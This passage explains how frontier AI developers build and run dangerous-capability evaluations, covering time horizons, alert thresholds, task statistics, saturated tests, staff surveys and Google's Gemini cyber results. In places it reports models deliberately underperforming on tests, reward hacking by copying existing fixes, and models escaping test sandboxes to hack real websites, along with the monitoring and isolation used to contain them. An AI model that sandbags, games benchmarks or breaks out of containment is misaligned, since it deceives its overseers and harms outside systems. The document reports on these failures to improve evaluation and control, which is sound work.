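A developer with many models can't fully assess every one. The Frontier Model Forum describes a less intensive method called relative capability assessment, which compares a new model with one the developer has already assessed. The new model presents acceptable risk if it is less capable than a model the developer judged safe without safeguards. It may also be acceptable if it is about as capable as a model that needed safeguards, provided it has similar safeguards.

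Suppose a developer's largest model scored 40% on a set of biology tests, and a thorough assessment found that the model was well below the threshold. If a smaller new model consistently scores around 30% on the same tests, the developer has little reason to run a trial with novices.

These comparisons mostly use automated benchmarks and take days. General tests of reasoning and science are useful because their scores tend to rise along with more specialised abilities. During training, before the model is ready for ordinary tests, developers can also track perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text. Developers need to prompt both models the same way, compare them at similar stages of development, and use benchmarks that are not saturated. If both models score 98%, the new one could be much more capable without the test showing it.

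The method carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment. If poor elicitation made the old model look safe, every model that scores below it will look safe too. Small improvements can also add up. If each of five models is 10% better than the one before, the last is 61% better than the original model. Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided this by comparing each new model with the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment.

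A new kind of ability can also make the comparison misleading. A model that can interpret photographs of a failed experiment might score lower than its predecessor on written biology questions and still help a novice more. In such cases, the Forum recommends asking subject experts whether the new ability removes a bottleneck. It also advises developers to investigate unexpectedly low scores, since these may come from a faulty test or a model deliberately underperforming.

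### Time horizons

METR later developed its graded tasks into the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. When a model with a ten-hour horizon completes a ten-hour task, it usually takes much less than ten hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of their successful attempts as each task's length. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that rate is 50%.

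The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) uses this formula:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls with task length. If h is 40 hours, the 80% horizon is 10 hours when β is 1 and 2.5 hours when β is 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability. A developer worried about an attacker who can retry easily should look at horizons for low success rates, while one worried about automated research probably also needs horizons for higher success rates.

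| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The last figure comes from METR's November 2026 chart update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays it from the news site The Information, along with an estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months.

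### What the horizon measures badly

Horizon estimates are least precise for the strongest models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width of the interval to a shortage of very long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. By May, METR was warning that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

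The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is a little over four months of progress, which is tolerable in a long-term forecast but serious for a developer deciding whether to release a model next week.

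Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people took. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

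The biggest limitation for a dangerous-capability suite is the choice of tasks. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer visually than for software work, so a software horizon is a poor guide to a model's ability in virology. Most of METR's original tasks also had answers that a program could check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's work in November to tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. Newer models had nevertheless moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations within a year.

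Data from inside AI companies suggest a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares companies' figures for real work at an 80% success rate with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of that difference may come from the extrapolation, but the comparison is a good reason not to treat a week-long horizon as evidence that a model can do a researcher's job for a week.

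AISI reported similar trends for cybersecurity in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. Models completed half of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. Anyone following those figures had about a year's notice before OpenAI's models beat AISI's hardest cyber range.

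### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

A trend gives useful warning only if somebody has decided when to act on it. Google sets alert thresholds to signal that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. An alert threshold can be based on expert judgement and other information as well as test scores. The safety buffer is the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level.

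The necessary buffer depends on how fast models improve and how often the developer tests them. Suppose a developer considers a time horizon of 160 hours dangerous and tests every six months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, between tests, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 50 hours. With the older doubling time of about 6.5 months, the growth factor is only 1.9 and the alert threshold could be 84 hours. A developer who relied on the older trend would get no alert from a 60-hour model, even though its successor could pass 160 hours before the next test. If the measured horizon might also be half the true one, the alert threshold under the faster trend has to fall to about 25 hours.

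Google may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and analyses the risk, with help from internal and external experts as needed. It then prepares a response plan, which usually centres on stronger security and safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold.

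This option is reasonable when a test turns out to be easier than its designers thought. But it also lets a company postpone expensive safeguards by moving the mark after seeing the score. Outsiders can judge whether the change was justified only if the company publishes the old mark, the new mark and its reasons.

### When to test again

Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version if that version is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the case that the model's risk is acceptable. To decide whether to repeat the assessment, Google checks versions of the model after training and may run lighter forms of its early warning evaluations.

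Earlier policies set fixed intervals. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google aimed to run a new evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a comprehensive assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed this way, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for those improvements because it could not measure their effect precisely.

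Anthropic's later worked example assumes that effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would trigger the assessment first. If the pace of progress doubled, a fourfold increase would take less than four months and would trigger the assessment instead. Having both triggers therefore protects against slow accumulation as well as sudden acceleration.

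Outsiders can easily check whether a developer has met a calendar deadline. Effective compute is only a rough guide to danger, because a small amount of specialised training could make a model much better at biology while barely raising its effective compute. Google's current approach can respond to such a change, but it depends on the company's judgement of what counts as material. A developer could combine the approaches by setting a latest date for the next assessment and using judgement only to bring it forward.

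### A model of missed danger

Developers also have to decide how to divide their effort between easier tests and tests at the threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this choice. The model places danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and gives each part of the scale a detection rate, which represents how good the tests for that level are. The measured danger is the highest level that any test detects. Tests in the model never produce false alarms, so the measurement can be too low but not too high.

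If the detection rate is a constant k, and a system's true danger is d units past the threshold, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is e^(−kd). With k = 0.5 and d = 5, this is about 8%.

In the simulations, the threshold is at 5 and danger rises by one unit per time step. Bova and colleagues compare strong testing with weaker testing with a quarter of the detection rate. When testing is equally good at every level of danger, strong testing detects the crossing after half a time step on average, and weaker testing takes about three times as long. They then reduce detection sharply above level 6, as if the evaluators had run out of money for harder tests.

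| Where the tests work well | Chance of never detecting the crossing, strong testing | Chance of never detecting the crossing, weaker testing |
|---|---|---|
| Across the whole scale | Close to zero | Just under 10% |
| Only up to level 6 | About 10% | About 40% |

If the threshold lies above the point where good testing stops, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80% in both cases.

Bova and colleagues also consider the reverse case, with poor tests below level 6 and good ones above it. Strong testing then still usually detects the crossing, but about one time step later. Until then, measured danger stays far below true danger, so decision makers have no reason to prepare. They might even cut spending on tests because they see little evidence of a threat.

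They conclude that a fixed budget should cover both harder tests and tests near the level of current models. Evaluators who test only slightly beyond what models can already do underestimate danger by more each time, while those who test only at the threshold see no trend. Delaying the tests also makes them more expensive, because evaluators then have less time to build them and know less about how fast danger is rising.

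In another simulation, of competition between companies, spending on new tests starts high and falls as commercial pressure grows. The early tests keep measurements accurate for a while, but models then become too capable for them to measure, and the error rises suddenly just past the threshold. A suite's past accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it will stay accurate.

These numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues could not work out detection rates from real evaluation reports. They also assume there are no false alarms, which favours testing because an extra test can then never do harm. The general advice still seems sound, since it depends mainly on the fact that a suite can't detect a level of danger it has no tests for.

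### Whether extrapolation works near the threshold

The main objection to relying on easier tests is that they become less informative as models approach the danger level. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this. Even a large measurement error doesn't matter when a model is far below a threshold, but a small improvement on a benchmark could be a meaningful step towards danger when the model is close to it. Suppose an attack requires five skills and a model has four. When it acquires the fifth, its average score rises only from 80% to 100%, but it can now complete an attack that it couldn't complete at all before.

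Experienced forecasters also make large errors. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, more than twice that of a model released two and a half months earlier. By November, the best models had time horizons of about a working week, near the top of Cotra's range.

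Testing more often reduces how much progress can go unobserved. At the current doubling time, horizons grow about 3.2-fold in six months but only 1.2-fold in one month. But frequent testing doesn't fix a shortage of hard tasks. METR could have tested Claude Opus 4.6 every week and still have been unsure whether its horizon was 5 hours or 66. David Rein of METR called such measurements "extremely noisy" in a comment quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI.

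A buffer wide enough to cover measurement error as well as progress can be too wide to be useful. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the central estimate. To cover that error and six months of progress, the developer with a 160-hour threshold would need an alert threshold of about 9 hours. Today's leading models would all exceed it, so the alert could no longer show which of them needed urgent attention.

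The remaining option is to take precautions whenever the evidence is unclear. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to err on the side of sending too many models for further testing. METR's 2024 protocol recommended that developers often respond to a worrying score by pausing to build better tests, since expensive protections might address a risk that doesn't exist. METR also warned that a developer under pressure could design the new tests to give the answer it wanted.

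Precaution is the only one of these responses that still works when the measurement fails, and it is most practical when the developer can accept a temporary restriction, such as a limited release. Easier tests then only have to show when the developer should start building safeguards and run the threshold tests.

### When easier tests are unnecessary

Irregular holds that evaluations below the threshold are important in some cases, "but not always", and that a suite of equally difficult tasks can also be useful. The choice depends on the decision the suite serves. If an authority has to approve or reject one finished system and will not consider its successors, a trend is of little use, and the money is better spent on more tasks at the threshold. A company that will train another model within months still needs tasks below the threshold to follow the trend.

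Even the authority should keep a few easy tasks to check its own work. In its protocol, METR asks evaluators to confirm that success approaches 100% as tasks get easier. If a model that writes good software fails a two-minute coding task, the most likely cause is a broken tool or a badly written prompt, which may also explain its score of zero on the hard tasks.

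## Assembling the suite, running it and keeping it useful

A designer with good tests at and below the threshold still has to decide how many of each to include, how to combine the results and when to run them. No suite can contain every software flaw or laboratory problem a model might meet, so Gekker and colleagues ask how many similar tasks a model has to fail before testers can conclude that it would probably fail the others too.

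### Coverage and overlap

Gekker and colleagues want a suite to vary anything that might affect a model's performance. In a suite on finding software flaws, this includes the type of flaw, the programming language and the setting of the attack. Even a different coding style or some irrelevant text can noticeably change a model's success rate.

Ten types of flaw, five languages and four settings make 200 combinations. Forty tasks can't cover them all, but they can include every type four times and every language eight times. This spread helps the suite detect uneven progress. If a developer trains its next model on far more code in one language, the model may improve sharply at attacking programs written in that language, and a suite that uses only other languages will miss the change.

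Designers can also vary the kind of test. Irregular considers question-and-answer tests useful for checking knowledge and refusals but usually not enough to measure the ability to attack. Capture-the-flag exercises suit narrow skills such as finding a flaw. Simulated networks can test a whole operation or a single skill such as lateral movement. Evasion tests measure whether a model can avoid security products. The authority worried about insiders would mainly need simulated networks and evasion tests.

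Using several similar tests reduces the effect of luck and hidden assumptions. A capable model can fail a task because the task's author expected it to use a tool it had no reason to use, and a weak model can occasionally get the answer by chance. Gekker and colleagues recommend including enough similar evaluations that one such accident doesn't decide the result.

If a single test detects a dangerous capability 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time, running five such tests and taking the majority result raises the detection rate to 94% and lowers the false alarm rate to less than 1%. These figures assume that the tests make their mistakes independently. Five tests by one author who makes the same assumption each time will tend to fail together, so using several tests helps most when they differ in format and authorship.

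### Quality, quantity and secrecy

A fixed budget can fund a few carefully made evaluations or many rough ones. Irregular and Gekker et al. warn against both extremes, because evaluators can rarely draw a conclusion from one excellent test or from many poor ones.

In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit without building more hard tasks. On a separate open-ended research task, METR saw the model choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information. These weaknesses are easy to miss in a test with a fixed answer.

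When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, including one that required open-ended research and a written report. The benchmarks gave METR broad coverage for little effort, but it had to rely on Anthropic for the scores.

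Designers also have to decide whether to publish the tasks. Public tasks let outsiders check the test and compare models from different companies, but models can find the answers. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain audited how models passed SWE-bench Pro, a test made from real software bugs that programmers had fixed. In 63% of its successes, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. Scores dropped sharply when the testers hid the code's history and restricted internet access. Jain works at Cursor, which sells a coding tool, but any test built from solved public problems could have the same weakness.

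Using unpublished research is one way to avoid this problem. In a "shadow evaluation", researchers give an AI agent the research question from an unpublished paper, along with several days and a budget for experiments. The paper's authors then grade the result. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question. But each test needs willing authors, and it loses its main advantage once the paper is public.

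Private tests make a developer's conclusions harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal evaluations and other unpublished evidence, and METR could examine some of it only because Anthropic shared it in confidence. A developer can publish a few sample tasks and the scoring rules while keeping the rest private, but readers then have to trust that the samples are representative.

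A suite can also change its tasks at random or based on how well the model is doing. This can give testers more information from each run, since they spend less time on tasks that are far too easy or too hard. Irregular warns that changing the tasks can also make the suite inconsistent. If two models received different tasks, a difference in their scores may come from the tasks.

### Why one combined score can mislead

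Gekker and colleagues argue that the danger of a model that succeeds at, for example, 5% of a suite's tasks depends on the threat model. A criminal who uses it against 100 similar companies, and doesn't care which ones are breached, could expect about five break-ins if the test reflects real conditions. An attacker who needs it to complete three separate steps against one target, each with a 5% chance of success, would succeed about once in 8,000 attempts.

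A combined score can also hide a specialised ability. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses Model 2, an unreleased Anthropic model that was only 1.5 points ahead on an index combining many benchmarks, which Mowshowitz equates to about one month of progress. On CoBench, where models find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't give it many general skills. A developer worried about automated research would learn much more from the CoBench result.

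For these reasons Gekker and colleagues usually recommend several scores, none of them a simple pass or fail. The scores also have to make sense to the people making the decision, who may know little about the subject. The AI Security Institute therefore sorts cyber tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. An official with no security training can understand what it means for a model to complete most apprentice tasks and few expert ones.

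Designers also have to decide which kind of risk the scores describe. Gekker and colleagues distinguish absolute risk, which comes directly from the model, from marginal risk, which is the increase over what other technology already makes possible. Residual risk is what remains if nobody gets past the safeguards. If a new model succeeds at 5% of tasks and a free tool already succeeds at the same ones, the model may pose considerable absolute risk but almost no marginal risk.

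### Error bars and the number of tasks

The Frontier Model Forum recommends running evaluations several times with varied prompts and notes that developers may report error margins or confidence intervals, because a small difference in performance can change the verdict. Some developers also write down their scoring rules and plans for statistical analysis before they begin. This makes it harder to adjust the criteria to suit the result, although testers often discover design flaws only during the test.

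The Forum gives no minimum number of tasks, but ordinary statistics gives a rough guide. If a model succeeds at a proportion p of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that succeeds half the time, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points with 25 tasks, 10 points with 100 tasks and 5 points with 400. To halve that margin, designers need four times as many tasks.

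In the published CoBench results, Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, 4.5 points more than Mythos 5. If each model had taken a separate set of tasks, that gap would need about 940 tasks per model to be statistically significant, and the 12.5-point gap between Mythos 5 and Model 2 would need about 120. Giving the models the same tasks reduces these numbers, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other.

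The choice of tasks can also bias a comparison in ways that error bars don't capture. Anthropic excluded tasks from CoBench that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. This lowers that model's score relative to the others, so its lead over Mythos 5 might have been larger on an unfiltered set.

Repeating a task shows how reliably the model solves it, but gives little information about tasks outside the suite. Ten attempts at each of 25 tasks are much less informative than one attempt at each of 250, because the same 25 tasks may be easy for the model every time.

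A score of zero needs an error bar too. A model exactly at the infrastructure authority's 10% danger level would fail ten independent tasks in a row 35% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence of safety. It takes 29 failures to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 if the danger level is 1%. A suite with a handful of hard tasks therefore can't rule out a rare success, however carefully its designers made each task.

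### The order of testing

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and running every test on each one would be far too expensive. They run cheap tests often and keep the expensive ones for models that might be close to a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes this order but notes that in practice some stages overlap or run in parallel.

| When | Tests | Typical time |
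|---|---|---|
| During training | Text prediction and small sets of benchmark questions | Repeated throughout |
| After training | Automated comparison with earlier models | Days |
| Near a threshold | Bottleneck tests, with expert review | A few days to a couple of weeks |
| After a model passes the bottleneck tests | Realistic simulations, including trials with people | Often months |

Some developers decide before training which models to test. They may exempt a model that uses less than a certain amount of computing power, unless it is specialised in a risky field, for instance because it is trained mainly on biological sequences.

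OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main stages, scalable evaluations and deep dives. Scalable evaluations are automated, so OpenAI can run them on many versions of a model. Deep dives gather further evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold, for example by having experts probe the model or outside organisations run laboratory studies. Google similarly checks for a material improvement in capability to decide whether a later version needs another full assessment.

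Frequent testing produces more false alarms. If a test wrongly flags a harmless checkpoint 5% of the time, and its errors are independent, testing 20 harmless checkpoints gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Developers can respond by repeating the test on the flagged checkpoint or using a more thorough test. They should be wary of raising the score that triggers an alarm to reduce alarms, because that would also make the test less likely to catch a dangerous model.

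An early test may also measure a different model from the one people eventually use. For example, METR's (2026) summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November, contained observations from 23 September, based on an early snapshot of the model. Some developers are trying to assess an earlier checkpoint thoroughly and then use automated measurements to confirm that later training hasn't changed the model too much. The Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable.

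How early developers have to test depends on the danger. Misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide access to the model, so developers can test for it close to release. A model that can act autonomously or deceive its testers could cause harm inside the company, and a sophisticated attacker could steal the weights during training. Developers have to start testing for these dangers before staff use the model widely.

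Anthropic now reviews models before internal use as well as before release. According to Mowshowitz, the first review is much shorter than the second and uses evidence mostly or entirely from older checkpoints. Anthropic also initially limited Model 2 to parts of the company with better controls. Mowshowitz suggests the main review should perhaps come before widespread internal use, since internal use may be the most dangerous stage. That would be safer for a model much stronger than its predecessors, but it would delay the evidence developers get from watching the model in use.

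### When tests stop ruling out danger

Even a well-designed suite may remain useful for only a few months. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that scores on OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. At that pace, scores would have reached 100% about six weeks later. Gekker and colleagues advise designers to estimate a suite's useful life at the start and plan its maintenance accordingly.

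A saturated test can no longer rule out danger, and Anthropic's tests of AI research reached this point in 2026. By February, models had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations, so its *Risk Report* (2026) based its judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In April, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the best human performance on all the automated research tasks, and the suite could no longer distinguish between stronger models.

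Models have far exceeded the human reference on one of Anthropic's tests, in which they speed up code that trains a small AI model. A skilled researcher takes four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and less than a year later Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up. Yet Anthropic concluded from daily use that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The test has a fixed goal and a score the model can check as it works, while a senior researcher also has to decide which problems are worth solving.

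Anthropic kept the automated tasks in its April report on Mythos Preview but added survey results and examples of where the model fell short of Anthropic's staff. The problem remained in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's clearest evaluations no longer registered gains in capability.

Saturation can also make a high score hard to interpret. In September, on a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic noted that the test appeared saturated and measured performance in simulation. The result did not show whether the model would manipulate real people effectively, but it removed one reason for thinking that it couldn't.

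### Staff surveys and research speed

Anthropic's replacements for automated tests rely partly on opinion and partly on measurement. The company surveys employees on whether a model could do a researcher's job. It also uses CoBench, a set of problems from its real work, and considers a score of 85% representative of a model that could fully substitute for its research staff. Model 2 scored 62.8%, well below that. CoBench covers problems that people have already identified and solved, so a model could pass it and still be poor at choosing what to investigate.

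Anthropic also looks at how AI affects its own research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Although this share is easy to measure, it is hard to relate to danger because writing code is only part of research. Anthropic's threshold concerns the speed of overall progress, and in August the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

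When individuals work faster, progress doesn't speed up by the same factor. Suppose half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments and AI makes the other half four times faster. The project then takes 62.5% of the original time, so it is only 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic made a similar point about Mythos Preview, arguing that a roughly fourfold gain in productivity did not double progress.

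The main objection to the surveys is that they are subjective and that the company writes, conducts and interprets them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February survey in detail. The survey's crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so sixteen people who each believed there was a 45% chance would have given the same answer as sixteen who thought it impossible.

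The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to the capability level Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the table containing the main question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 respondents initially chose an option other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their views, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in summaries of these conversations, but following up only the worrying answers can still bias a survey towards reassuring results.

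In its original review, METR (2026) also found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, although Anthropic had counted the person as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. It concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside the report, including its own evaluations and months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

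METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an answer option for probabilities below 1% or a question that accepts any percentage. It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency over time and how much a company spends on different parts of AI research. These measures depend less on opinion, though someone still has to judge how much of a change comes from AI.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that asking employees, managers and leaders for their views, through something like a survey, is among the best ways to assess how much AI speeds up their labour, especially for models that outsiders can't use. It also criticises Anthropic for not making publicly clear what it means by the fourfold figure.

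Employees know things that a test can't capture, such as whether a model's suggestions hold up after a week of work. But they may be poor judges of their own productivity, and METR doubts that people with little experience of a new model can judge the most it could achieve. The subjectivity seems less damaging than the vague questions, which a company can easily fix. If the company asked for exact probabilities, repeated the same questions for each model and published the full range of answers, the survey would at least show whether opinion was moving towards the threshold.

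Outside evaluators can reduce the conflict of interest, though they also rely on judgement. In November METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but it was uncertain. It based this view mainly on API access and some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR directs readers to a separate assessment of research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information. Such access matters more as automated tests saturate, because most of the remaining evidence is inside the company.

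### The hazard of running hard tests

A realistic cyber test gives a capable model a target and tools, and often uses a version of the model trained without refusals. If the barrier around the test fails, the model may pursue its goal on real systems. The Hugging Face break-in began this way during a test at OpenAI, and models from other developers have also reached outside systems during tests.

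Anthropic said in September 2026 that testers had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. Human mistakes and the models' behaviour therefore both contributed, and fixing one would not fix the other.

Anthropic also took a long time to notice that models had unintended internet access during the tests. Mowshowitz writes that this happened 141,006 times, including three incidents in which models hacked real websites. The company discovered this only through a large retrospective review prompted by OpenAI's incident. Testers who check only whether a model captured the flag can easily miss how it did so.

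The incidents changed Anthropic's view of its models as well as of its security. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and cited the incidents as a reason. A test meant to measure ability had produced evidence about how models behave when given a real opportunity to cause harm.

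OpenAI responded to its own incident by isolating higher-risk work more strictly from the internet and from other internal networks. It designed the new controls so that breaking through one would not by itself give a model access to either. Mowshowitz similarly argues that testers should assume a model can escape its test environment, and notes that Anthropic mostly assumes this. Under this assumption, if one barrier is misconfigured, the others should still contain the model.

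OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had not covered every training run and test that used tools. Automated detectors now inspect the model's internal activity and pass possible problems to more powerful systems. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the work. A model could do a lot of damage in an hour, so monitoring can't replace isolation.

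These precautions require more computing power and can delay work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. In August, a significant number of runs involving Astra were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments. These included some of the tests that would show how dangerous the model was.

Safety frameworks usually require stronger security in response to a test result, but a dangerous model needs that security during the test. The developer therefore has to choose protections based on a forecast or the results of easier tests. OpenAI based its precautions with Astra on such early evaluations. Cheap early tests are useful even when they can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, because they can help the developer decide how much protection the next test needs.

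## From scores to a verdict: three published cases

Once a suite has produced scores, someone has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold. In 2025, Google decided that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its cyber threshold. Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for known weapons, and OpenAI concluded in 2026 that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. All three companies published much of their evidence.

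### Google's cyber tests on Gemini

Google's cyber CCL depends on how much a model helps attackers, so its testers try to estimate how much cheaper the model would make a serious attack. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), they studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and computer worms. They worked with outside specialists to split each attack into seven phases and estimate what each phase cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. For example, if one phase accounts for 40% of the cost and a model halves the work in it, the whole attack becomes 20% cheaper.

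Google picked four key skills from these attacks: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Its first set of tests has 50 capture-the-flag challenges on these skills. Twelve are rated hard, meaning they would challenge an experienced professional. Each challenge covers a single bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The model can run commands, write scripts and search the web.

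Google expected these challenges to become too easy for models, so it commissioned a harder set of 13 that simulate complete attacks. One might require a model to scout a network, break in, map the machines inside and then break into another of them.

| Model | Hard challenges on single skills | Complete attacks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 models | 6 of 12 | No result given | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
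| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 of 12 | 0 of 13 | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the alert threshold, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think followed in the summer of 2025. By November, Gemini 3 Pro had nearly doubled the number of hard challenges solved but received the same verdict. The alert threshold could no longer distinguish a model that solved half the hard challenges from one that solved almost all of them, so Google based its decision mainly on the complete attacks.

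Google scored the hard challenges cautiously. Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11 it solved. Specialists read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted them as successes.

The zero on complete attacks is harder to interpret. Google gives a model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model fails 200 independent attempts, its true success rate is probably below about 1.5%. After only 10 failures, it could still be as high as about 26%. Google also called these results preliminary.

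More basically, the test doesn't match the threshold. The CCL is about uplift, which a model can provide without completing an attack alone. A criminal who can already map a network and needs help only with the break-in would benefit from a model that can break in, even if it fails at a later stage of every attack. Google's cost estimates allow for this by counting partial automation, but its published result for the 13 attacks counts only complete successes. Success rates for each stage would have been much better evidence about uplift.

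Google also had evidence from outside testers, who found that Gemini 3 Pro did certain tasks faster than people, such as well-defined tool use and basic reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but was weaker on hard tasks. Google's cybersecurity experts considered this consistent with their own results. The verdict seems plausible for a model that could not finish any simulated attack, but it relied on the experts' judgement of how much partial help matters.

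Google kept its cyber protections in place as a precaution. Its next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents.

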